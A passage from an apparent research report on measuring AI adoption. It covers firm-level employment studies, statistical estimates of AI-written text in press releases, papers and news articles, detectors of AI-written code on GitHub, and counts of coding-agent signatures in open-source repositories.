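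The comparison group had a similar effect for Rice and Guerrini, who found no employment effect until they matched adopters to similar firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison is the closest to the one that inflated the payments results. If it also inflated their estimates, it would have hidden part of a decline and could not have produced one. The choice of comparison group therefore changes the size of the estimates considerably but does not explain why their signs differ.

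The preferred comparison in the payments study also has a weakness. It sorts later adopters into intensity groups using their headcount just before they adopt, which is after the months in which they serve as the comparison. Suppose two firms have 20 employees in January 2024, and both start spending $400 a month on AI in January 2025. If one has grown to 40 employees by then and the other still has 20, they spend $10 and $20 per employee. With a dividing line of $15, the firm that grew joins the low group and the firm that didn't joins the high group. Heavy spenders that adopted in early 2024 would then look better than they should, because they would be compared with a firm placed in the high group partly because it did not grow. The low group would look worse than it should for the opposite reason.

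The size of this bias is unknown, and it would vanish if AI budgets rose in line with staff numbers. Kharazian and colleagues found a warning sign in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months they tested, when the high group's headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. The low group's headcount did not differ significantly in any of the 11 months.

Competition could distort all three comparisons. Kharazian, replying to readers on Ramp Economics Lab, thought it likely that firms using AI would take a share of employment from firms that don't. If so, part of the measured gap comes from the comparison firms shrinking, and growth at adopters is weak evidence of how the total number of jobs is changing.

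### Yes or no, or how much

The job-postings and earnings-call studies sort firms into adopters and non-adopters. The payments study finds that whether a firm pays AI vendors barely predicts headcount and that only the amount it pays matters. If so, the other two studies average a few heavy users with many light ones.

Low spending intensity would explain an effect close to zero in the other studies, but they found negative effects. For intensity to explain the difference, most firms in those studies would have to be using AI in ways that cut jobs, yet the low-intensity payers, which should resemble them, cut none. A job posting for an AI integrator also isn't a sign of shallow use. Spending per employee may not measure how deeply a firm has integrated AI. A ten-person design agency can spend $35 per employee on subscriptions without changing anyone's job, while an insurer can spend $3 per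 employee on a system that removes the need for junior claims staff.

### What would decide between them

The most useful test would compare the proxies on the same firms. Revelio already supplies the workforce records for both studies and the job postings for Hosseini and Lichtinger's, so Ramp and Revelio could probably run most of it themselves. They would flag integrator postings among the 21,559 firms and divide the firms into four groups: those that only paid for AI, only advertised for an integrator, did both or did neither. Every group would need the same comparison rule, months and definition of a junior job.

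If the two proxies conflict because they select different firms, they should agree among firms of similar size, age and funding. For example, junior employment at a 500-person firm would follow the same path whether a payment or a job posting revealed its AI use. If the proxies still disagree among similar firms, they are measuring different kinds of adoption, and the firms to study would be those that advertised AI jobs but paid AI vendors little.

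The economists could test the 10.2% estimate by adding the dates of funding rounds and comparing firms that raised money in the same quarter. If the estimate shrinks towards zero, the funding explains the hiring. Assigning each comparison firm to an intensity group without using its later headcount would remove the other suspected bias.

None of this would show that AI caused the remaining difference, because firms would still have chosen to buy it. A vendor could get stronger evidence by giving subscriptions to a random half of the firms on a waiting list and tracking headcount in both halves for two years. The trial would need thousands of firms to detect an effect as small as executives expect, which the Atlanta Fed (2026) found to be a 1.2% fall in headcount over three years.

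## AI-written text in public documents

An employee who drafts a press release with a free chatbot leaves no payment record, but the published text may carry traces of the chatbot's style. Language models use some words far more often than people do. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied peer reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences, including ICLR. In ICLR's first round of reviews after ChatGPT's release, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as before, and 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate".

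### Why a share is easier to estimate than a single text

Words that AI uses often, such as "meticulous", also appear in human writing, so finding one in a document is weak evidence that AI wrote it. Suppose such a word appears in 5% of human-written texts and 20% of AI-written ones, and AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 texts. About 450 human texts and 200 AI texts will contain the word. A researcher who labels all 650 as AI-written will be wrong about more than two thirds of them and will miss 800 of the AI texts.

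The total is much more informative. If the word is treated as a test with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, which is the true share. Chance would typically move this estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, but by about 16 points in a collection of only 100 texts, so the method needs many documents.

### The mixture method

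Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They treat each text as a draw from a mixture of human and AI writing:

**(1 − a)P + aQ**

Here P(x) is the probability that a person would produce text x, Q(x) is the probability that an AI model would, and *a* is the share of AI text. The estimate is the value of *a* that makes the observed texts most likely, which is the value that maximises the sum over all texts of

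log[(1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)]

In the example, a text contains the word with probability 0.05 + 0.15a, so the sum is

650 × log(0.05 + 0.15a) + 9,350 × log(0.95 − 0.15a)

It equals −2,427 when *a* is 0, −2,405 when *a* is 0.10 and −2,421 when *a* is 0.20. It peaks at 0.10, which matches the result of the correction.

In practice, the method uses many words. To calculate the probability of a text, the researchers multiply together one number for each word on a list: the word's probability if the text contains it, or one minus that probability if it doesn't. This treats the words as independent, which they are not, so the method needs testing.

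For the conference reviews, Liang and colleagues used only adjectives and treated each sentence as a text. They took the human frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies from reviews a language model wrote when given the papers and the reviewers' instructions. To test the method, they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions. Its estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportion, compared with 6.2 points for the best detector that judged texts one at a time. On reviews from other conferences, the errors were 2.4 and 11.2 points.

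In tests, the estimate barely rose when ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar, but the method counted a full review as AI text when ChatGPT had expanded it from an outline. The estimates therefore leave out light proofreading, which is probably very common.

### Press releases, job advertisements, complaints and the United Nations

In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four kinds of public document, including 687,241 complaints about banks and lenders that American consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and press releases from United Nations country teams.

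| Documents | Before or just after ChatGPT | After the first surge | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 15.3% (August 2023) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Corporate press releases, Newswire | 2–3% | 24.3% (December 2023) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Corporate press releases, PRNewswire | 2–3% | 16.4% (December 2023) | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| UN press releases | 3.1% (early 2023) | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
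| LinkedIn job advertisements, small organisations | 0–2% | 6–10% (July 2023) | 5–10% (October 2023) |

The figures from before ChatGPT are false positives, since almost nobody had a language model to write with. The percentages are shares of sentences, although the researchers often describe them as shares of complaints or releases. An estimate of 24% could mean that AI wrote all of about a quarter of the releases or about a quarter of every release. It is therefore not an adoption rate and is not comparable with the share of firms that report AI use in BTOS.

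The researchers tested the method on these documents by taking 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT's release and building mixtures with AI shares from 0% to 25%. The errors were always below 3.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the estimates for complaints and press releases, but not with the estimate for all job advertisements, which was 3% to 4%.

The higher figures for job advertisements come from organisations that post no more than two a year, which placed 1.4 million of the 304 million advertisements. Among these organisations, AI text made up 14.1% at firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% at firms founded before 1980. By contrast, large firms lead in surveys and in advertisements for AI staff. Large firms may reuse old advertisements or have staff who rewrite a chatbot's draft, so a low share of AI text in their advertisements is poor evidence that they use little AI.

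The same researchers also examined patent applications. Because applications are published after an 18-month delay, they had too few from after ChatGPT's release to draw firm conclusions, and reported only a "(very) moderate uptick" in patents published in late 2024. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) reports indirect evidence from Australia, where people without an attorney filed 174% more provisional applications in the first ten months of 2025 than the average for the previous five years. Cheap AI drafting would explain the increase, but the figure counts filings, not AI-written text.

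### The plateau after 2023

All the curves stayed flat for three to five months after ChatGPT's release, rose steeply during 2023 and then levelled off, except the UN's, which kept climbing slowly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the people most willing to use AI may all have started by then, or that newer models and more skilful users leave fewer traces.

Saturation probably doesn't fully explain why the press release curves went flat, because AI use reported in BTOS was still rising at the time. Writing was probably one of the first uses of ChatGPT, so it could have levelled off before other uses, but the method could also have missed later growth.

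The example with one telltale word shows how. The word appears in 6.5% of texts, and three quite different situations would produce that figure:

| Human texts with the word | AI texts with the word | True share of AI text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 6.5% | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, newer models use the word half as often. In the third, people have picked it up from the models. A researcher who still relies on the original frequencies will report 10% in every case.

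There is good evidence that words associated with AI writing rise and then fall in use. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Of 17 words known as signs of AI writing, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 compared with 2021–2022, but only six were still at that level by 2026. The researchers conclude that the 2024 spike came from a single generation of models.

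Writers may also have learned to delete these words. Research reviewed in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that "delve" became less common after many people discussed it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous markers kept rising. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked at the 100 words in scientific abstracts that best fit a pattern of rising and then falling. Many more of them were style words in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier three-year windows, while the number of topic words changed much less. Either deletion by writers or changes in the models would produce this result.

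Liang and colleagues advised researchers in 2024 to generate their reference texts with the model people were most likely to be using. That was practical when ChatGPT had 76% of internet traffic to generative AI services, and a version of their method fitted only to GPT-3.5 text still detected GPT-4's writing. Following this advice is much harder when writers choose among many models that change every few months.

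### Estimating without AI reference texts

Two teams estimated the AI share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) attribute the difference to the reference texts, which each team generated with its own prompts and models. Their own method doesn't use reference texts.

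For a single word, the mixture equation gives

a = (observed share − human share) / (AI share − human share)

The AI share is unknown, but it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it can be, so

**a ≥ (observed share − human share) / (1 − human share)**

The researchers extended the 2018–2022 trend to estimate what share of biomedical abstracts would contain the word "these" without AI. The trend predicted 33% for December 2025, but the actual figure was 50%. AI must therefore have had a part in at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of that month's abstracts.

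The floor based on "these" alone is weak, because many AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set, drawn from 379 words that had become unusually common by 2024. If almost every AI-edited paper contains a word from the set, the floor is close to the true figure. The researchers tried sets of different sizes and kept the highest floor that was not too noisy. In simulations where the share of AI-edited papers was known, the result was within two points of it.

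Applied to nearly 1.2 million biomedical papers, the method found signs of AI writing in 77% of those from 2025 and 89% of those from December 2025. The share of abstracts with such signs rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, so writing in this field was still changing quickly after estimated AI use in press releases had leveled off. The 89% figure is closer to a measure of how many papers used AI than of how much AI text they contain, because one AI-edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count. Among random 255-word passages from that December, 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections showed signs of AI writing.

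These estimates are far above earlier ones. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) gave a lower bound of about 150,000 LLM-assisted papers a year, or 10% of those indexed in PubMed. Later studies that also measured the gap between observed and expected word use put the 2024 figure at 12% to 16%, compared with 52% of full papers by the new method. The older figures were valid as lower bounds but poor estimates of the actual level.

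The new method's weak point is the human trend, which the researchers have to extend three years past ChatGPT's release. Suppose the chosen words appear in 99% of papers and the trend predicts 90% without AI. The method then estimates that 0.09 / 0.10 = 90% of papers show AI writing. If people had picked up enough AI vocabulary to raise the share without AI to 95%, the correct answer would be 80%, and at 98% it would be 50%. Modest borrowing wouldn't overturn the conclusion that most papers show AI writing, but heavy borrowing could. Holzwarth and colleagues think changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. They cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing. I expect the share of papers to be somewhat higher than the share of researchers, since most papers have several authors.

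Heavy editing makes the method underestimate AI use, probably more for some groups than others. Its estimate for 2025 was 28% for papers from the United Kingdom and 85% for papers from South Korea. Non-native speakers have more reason to use AI for their English, but *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* raises the possibility that native speakers use it just as often and are better at removing the unnatural words. A ranking of countries or firms by AI text may therefore partly reflect how carefully they edit.

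### Detected and declared use

Some researchers measure non-disclosure directly by comparing the AI use they detect with the use that authors declare. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector that labels each article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, flagged 9.1% of them. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

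The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. In 193 of them (96.5%) the author disclosed no AI use, and 94% of the publishers disclosed nothing either. Most of the articles broke no published rule, because 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI.

This design depends on Pangram raising few false alarms. The researchers tested this on opinion pieces published in three national newspapers before December 2022, and Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 1% of the flagged articles in the main sample would be false alarms. The share would be one in seven for news articles at the three national papers, where Pangram flagged only 0.7%. The test matters because some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker.

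Pangram's sensitivity is less certain. A second detector agreed with only 78% of Pangram's AI flags in a sample of 500, and detectors in general do worse on edited or paraphrased text. The 9.1% figure could easily be too low. The 96.5% figure is more reliable, but it applies only to articles in which Pangram detected AI use.

The gap between declared and estimated AI use is also large in science. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) applied the mixture method to 5.2 million papers from 5,114 journals. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure, but AI text grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 with searchable full text, 76 declared AI help with writing. By early 2025 the declared share had reached 0.43%, and the estimated AI share was about 40 times as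 high.

That ratio is rough. It divides a share of text by a share of papers, and since a paper can be partly AI-written, the true gap between users and declarers may be wider. The gap could also be narrower, because He and Bu counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgments sections and may have missed the separate declaration that the publisher Elsevier asks authors for.

Authors disclose AI use much more often when asked to. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found declarations in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. But a disclosure may not describe how its authors used AI, since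 95 unrelated ICLR submissions contained identical statements.

Requiring disclosure does not guarantee honesty either. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report that Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to AACR journals in 2024, while fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use. Declared use can also rise because a journal adds a disclosure question to its submission form.

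Neither detection nor a general declaration shows how much of the underlying work AI did. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) compared economists' working papers that disclosed AI use with the same economists' papers that did not. Papers that disclosed using AI for tasks such as coding and data work credited more research assistants. Papers with AI-like prose, or that disclosed only help with writing, showed no consistent difference in length or number of assistants. At least in economics, prose style is a poor guide to whether AI helped with the research, and traces of that help are more likely to be in the code.

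## AI-written code detected by its style

Programmers leave a more detailed public record of their work than people in most professions. On GitHub, a website where they store and share code, every batch of changes (a *commit*) has an author and a date, and many programmers state where they live. Researchers with a detector of AI-written code could therefore estimate how much code AI writes in each country, quarter by quarter. This would measure how intensively programmers use AI without relying on surveys.

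In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built a detector that identifies AI-written Python code by its style. A revised version appeared in *Science* in January 2026.

### Building the detector

The researchers needed code whose origin was certain. For human-written code, they sampled Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To include some later code, they added hand-written solutions from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and HumanEval-X. This gave them about 4,000 human-written functions.

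They then made an AI counterpart for each one:

1. A language model read the human function and described in English what it does, including its inputs and outputs.
2. A second model received only the description and wrote a function that fits it.
3. The researchers trained a classifier on the labelled human and AI functions. They started from GraphCodeBERT, a model already trained on large amounts of code, and adjusted it to tell the two groups apart.

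Because both versions do the same job, the classifier can't succeed by learning which subjects people write about. The describer is separate from the writer because a model that had seen the original might copy its structure. The AI functions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to 31 million functions from 80 million commits made between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from all the American developers they could locate and from samples of 2,000 programmers in each of five other countries. They kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so small AI edits to existing functions don't count.

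### What a score of 0.964 means

The researchers tested the classifier on a random 20% of the labelled functions and got a ROC AUC of 0.964, meaning it gave a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96.4% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

A ROC AUC doesn't depend on where the researcher draws the line between "human" and "AI", so it is not an error rate. As a rough guide, if the scores for human and AI code followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.964 would allow a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.90 each.

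The score is probably a little too high. The test functions came from the same sources and the same three models as the training functions. The researchers also trained the classifier in ten rounds and kept the version that did best on the test functions, so the test was not fully independent.

### Estimates for the end of 2024

| Country | AI share of Python functions, 2025 preprint | *Science* version |
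| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

The right-hand column comes from *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an article by the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work. The American share was about 5% in 2022. According to the preprint, it rose sharply after the preview of GitHub Copilot (an AI assistant that suggests code as the programmer types) and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

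The data behind these figures end around the beginning of 2025, before most programmers had tried AI agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers December 2024 to April 2026, describes a wave of adoption in 2025. The share of AI-written functions is almost certainly much higher today, but the published series ends too early to show by how much.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

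Daniotti and colleagues don't report the raw share of functions that the classifier flags. They correct it with the Rogan–Gladen formula, taking the sensitivity and specificity from their labelled functions. That works only if the classifier makes mistakes on real GitHub code at the same rate as on the labelled functions. If it flags 30% of functions, the true share could be any of these:

| | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.50 |
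| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity 0.93 | 28% | 37% | 53% |
| Specificity 0.90 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Specificity 0.85 | 20% | 27% | 43% |

As with press releases from before ChatGPT, the early years provide a check on specificity. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of real human functions, but the researchers subtracted only the 7% they had measured on labelled ones. With a sensitivity of 0.90, their corrected estimate for 2020 would have been (0.15 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07), or about 10%, but they found roughly 0%. The average shares for 2019, plotted by how long users had been on GitHub, were also close to zero. So the correction for false positives was about right for code from that time.

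They also used the early years to test their finding that developers who used more AI made more commits. Before 2022, the share of a developer's code falsely detected as AI-written had no statistically significant relationship with the developer's output, although one p-value was as low as 0.05.

The check is weaker evidence for 2024. Human Python may have changed in four years, partly because programmers read AI-written code and may imitate it, just as human writers may have picked up words common in AI text. The only later human code in the training set is the HumanEval material, which contains solutions to short exercises, and the original HumanEval has only 164 of these. Still, human habits change gradually, and the estimates jumped soon after new AI tools came out, so the rise is much more certain than the exact level.

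Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined several detectors built for ordinary text and applied them to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. The combined detector flagged between 25% of files (in Java) and 45% (in TypeScript), and they reported these shares without correcting for the detector's errors. On their own test set, half of which was AI code, its precision was 0.716 and its sensitivity 0.722, which means it flagged about 29% of the human files. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 25% of the Java files even if nobody had used AI.

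The timing is also implausible. Wang and colleagues' estimated AI share for languages such as C++ and Java peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and fell to about 19% in the first quarter after its release. They attribute the fall to developers' caution, but false positives are a simpler explanation.

Differences between countries may also be partly an artefact. Daniotti and colleagues trained their classifier only on OpenAI's models, which programmers in China and Russia had trouble accessing. If many Chinese programmers used local models with a different style, the classifier would have missed more of their AI code. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, the Chinese estimate of 11.7% corresponds to a raw share flagged as AI-written of about 17%. If the sensitivity in China was actually 0.60, the true share was about 18%, which would narrow the gap with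 the United States but still leave China well behind. The researchers also acknowledge that many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub.

### From public code to company code

Most commercial code is private, so outsiders can't run a classifier on it. When Daniotti and colleagues estimate what AI-assisted coding is worth to the American economy, they assume that programmers inside companies use AI as much as those who publish on GitHub.

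The researchers' main support for this is that their estimate of around 30% is "remarkably similar" to the shares that Microsoft and Google have claimed for their own code, citing a news article for each company. This is weak evidence. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to quote a high number and are probably heavier users than most firms. At least one of the articles dates from May 2025, about five months after the GitHub data end, and AI use was growing quickly.

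The companies may also be counting lines, characters or accepted suggestions, and may include every language they use. If AI writes 30 of 100 functions, but its functions average 10 lines and the human ones average 25, it writes only about 15% of the lines. Two figures of 30% could therefore describe quite different amounts of AI use.

Differences in experience between open-source and company programmers probably have little effect on the share of code written by AI. In the *Science* version, according to Complexity Science Hub, AI wrote 37% of the code of less experienced programmers and 27% of the code of experienced ones, so a company that employed only experienced programmers would be close to the American average of 29%. Company policy could matter far more. A bank that bans outside AI tools might be near zero, while a software company that pays for an assistant for every engineer might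 be well above 30%.

A company could test the step directly by running the classifier on its own code and comparing the results with its logs of AI tool use. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, would be well placed to do this. Until someone publishes such a test, the GitHub estimate is a reasonable guess for American software firms as a group at the end of 2024 but a poor one for any particular firm.

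### Why newer models are harder to detect

The classifier depends on habits of style that differ between generations of models. Rahman (2026), in *From Observation to Explanation*, found that older models wrote fewer comments (notes that explain the code) than people do, while newer ones write more. A classifier that learned to treat sparse comments as a sign of AI would tend to label a newer model's heavily commented function as human.

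Rahman trained a separate detector for each of four models, using simple measurements such as the ratio of comments to code. On single functions, the ROC AUC was 0.96 for GPT-3.5, 0.80 for GPT-OSS and about 0.70 for two Claude models. Each detector was tested on code from the model it was trained on, so the lower scores aren't due to unfamiliar models. GPT-3.5 is easier to recognise by these measurements. It is also one of the three models in Daniotti and colleagues' training and test data, which may have raised their score of 0.964. Detectors that take the code itself as input can do better than those using simple measurements, and one that Rahman trained on nine models reached 0.99 on data like its training data.

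In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to running an up-to-date version of the test. They used the same describe-then-rewrite method with 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and trained several detectors on the results. One was CodeBERT, the predecessor of the model that Daniotti and colleagues used. They set each detector to flag 1% of human files and scored it by macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one score for each class, then averages the two scores. A detector that labels every file human-written scores between 33 and 40.

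| How AI contributed to the file | Macro F1 of CodeBERT |
| --- | --- |
| Wrote it from a description, same models as in training | 72.2 |
| Wrote it from a description, four unfamiliar models | 64.9 |
| Made small changes throughout a human file | 50.6 |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 41.6 |
| Continued a human file | 40.6 |

The detector scored about seven points lower on code from unfamiliar models. Its score fell far more when AI code was mixed with human code, and in the last two rows it was barely better than no detector. The strongest existing detector in the comparison had a ROC AUC between 0.945 and 0.963 on files that AI wrote from scratch, almost the same as Daniotti and colleagues' score. Its AUC fell to 0.647 and 0.565 when AI had changed or filled in parts of a human file.

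Daniotti and colleagues judge single functions, and only those that a commit has mostly rewritten, so human code elsewhere in a file doesn't dilute the evidence. But an assistant that adds a function to an existing project can copy the naming and layout of the surrounding code, while the models that wrote the functions used to train the detector were given only a description.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared code that developers had marked with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" with earlier human code of similar length from the same projects. Across more than 50 measurements, the differences were much smaller than laboratory studies had found. Developers who mark AI code may edit it more carefully than others do, so the differences could be larger in unmarked AI code.

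Detectors can make an estimate too low by missing AI code, or too high by labelling unfamiliar human code as AI. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) trained a range of detectors on solutions to algorithm problems. Their average macro F1 was 0.63 on similar code but 0.20 on research code and general software, well below random guessing. Some human programs were mislabelled as AI by every detector, but each AI program was correctly identified by at least one.

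*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) found the same kind of error in GPTSniffer, the detector whose design Daniotti and colleagues followed. GPTSniffer labelled practically everything as AI, including the human programs. Djire concludes that detectors stop working as models change, but the AI code in this test came from older tools such as ChatGPT and Code Llama, so newer models can't explain the error. The human code probably differed from GPTSniffer's training data. The test also included only 18 human solutions.

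None of these evaluations used Daniotti and colleagues' own classifier, so its error rates on 2026 code are unknown. False positives would raise the estimate and missed AI code would lower it, but nobody knows which effect would be larger. False positives can be kept low on older code. When Xu and colleagues ran their own detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, it flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. Keeping false positives low made the detector miss more AI code. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught fewer than half of the files that AI had worked on, and the share it caught varied widely with how people used AI.

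Daniotti and colleagues present their method as a way to monitor AI use in real time. Updating the AI-written half of the classifier's training data would be easy, since any new model can write functions from the existing descriptions. New human-written examples are harder to get. Code from 2018 is certain to be human but increasingly out of date, and researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote a function from 2026. Programmers could write new examples under supervision, but they may not code the way they do in their own projects when they are observed and given set tasks.

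## Signatures that coding agents leave in public code

Many coding agents leave a mark in public code, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. These *agent signatures* identify AI-written code without a style classifier having to infer it. Counting them gives only a lower bound on AI use.

Programmers and agents usually submit commits to a project that other people maintain by opening a *pull request*, which asks the maintainers to review the changes and merge them into the main version. One pull request can contain a single commit or fifty, and many commits never go through a pull request, so an agent's share of commits can be very different from its share of pull requests.

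### The marks and how they disappear

Agents leave four main kinds of mark:

- Co-author lines: Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, by default adds a line crediting Claude to the message that describes a commit.
- Bot accounts: GitHub's Copilot agent, which carries out whole tasks instead of completing lines of code, commits under an account of its own.
- Branch names: OpenAI's Codex works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, whose name starts with "codex/".
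- Instruction files: Files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md tell agents how a project works, for example which command runs its tests.

A search for only one kind of signature misses many of the traces that agents leave. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of 180 million repositories, found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot. *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026), a summary of that census, notes that a search for bot accounts alone would have found 3.3% of these commits, while a search of commit messages would have found about 96%. Codex, by contrast, rarely signs commits, so a count limited to commits misses nearly all of its work.

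Users can also remove most of the marks. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, list several ways. Claude Code has a setting that turns off the co-author line, some developers use instruction files to stop the agent from ever signing, and some commit the agent's work by hand. Maintainers may also *squash* a pull request, which combines its commits into one and can delete the co-author lines.

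Some projects tell coding agents whether to disclose AI use. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular repositories. Among those whose instructions to agents cover commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting AI, about twice the share that require it. For pull requests, 5.8% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. Marks of AI use on pull requests should therefore survive better than those on commits.

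### Projects with at least one trace

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of coding-agent adoption by project. It applied 196 search rules for 63 agents to 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. The data run from January 2025 to 21 February 2026.

Of the projects studied, 15,467 (12.1%) had agent files, including 2,606 that kept the files private but named them in a public list of files to exclude. Another 12,951 had no agent files but had at least one commit that an agent helped write. Together, the two groups make up 22.2% of the projects, compared with an estimate of 15% to 19% in October 2025.

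Robbes and colleagues then estimated how many projects use agents without leaving either trace. Of the projects with agent files, 61.03% also had marked commits. If commit marks reveal the same share of agent users among projects without files, the true number of users in that group is

12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 projects with files gives about 36,690, or 28.7%.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, which is doubtful here. A developer who hides one trace is more likely to hide the other, which makes the estimate too low. Some agents need an instruction file but never sign commits, which could make the estimate too high. The researchers call 28.7% their high estimate, but the true figure could be higher.

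The search rules rarely flag human work. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 each of the flagged commits, pull requests and files by hand, and 2% of the commits, 0.25% of the pull requests and none of the files were clear false alarms. They took all these examples from projects with both agent files and marked commits, where somebody was almost certainly using an agent. Precision may be lower in projects with only one of these traces.

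These percentages measure adoption, and a single marked commit is enough for a project to count as an adopter. Among projects with visible or hidden agent files and at least ten later commits, 27% had no marked commits, while in 18% agents had helped with more than a fifth of commits. Agent files were present in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth. A follow-up covered in *Agentic Very Much* (2026) found that adoption was more than twice as high in projects created after the first study's sample closed.

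Counts of instruction files can show false trends because projects change which file they use. Zarzycki found that 73.7% of the projects that added an instruction file between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% since May 2026. Most now start with AGENTS.md, which many agents can read. Someone who counted only CLAUDE.md files could conclude that Claude Code was becoming less popular with new users, even though its marks on pull requests were multiplying.

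### How the sample changes the result

The analyst firm RedMonk looked for marked commits in fifteen large open-source projects in the first half of 2026 and found that they made up less than 1%. It searched for two signals, an agent named as the author and an agent named as a co-author. The result is very different in the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the software packages that other programs depend on most:

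| Commits from January to June 2026 | Two signals | Four signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen large projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| 5,682 critical repositories | 3.57% | 4.13% |

The two additional signals are "Assisted-by" lines and labels specific to one tool. They raise the rate in either sample by about half a percentage point, whereas switching samples raises it by about three points. The choice of detector still matters in relative terms, since the two extra signals nearly double the rate in the fifteen projects.

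RedMonk chose projects with many contributors and deliberately favoured the programming language C. The focus on C probably lowered its figure, because Zarzycki found agent instructions in 13.0% of popular C repositories and 40.8% of popular repositories in TypeScript, a language common in web development.

Marked commits are concentrated in a few projects. In RedMonk's sample, 71 of the 94 marked commits came from two projects. In the larger sample, ten repositories produced 41% of the marked commits over the year to July 2026, and four fifths of the active repositories had none.

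Agents marked 6.84% of commits that year in NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. This was the highest rate of any large registry in the sample, but it mostly reflects Microsoft's use of its own agent. Microsoft's repositories supplied 2,716 of the 2,842 marked commits, and without them the rate is 0.88%.

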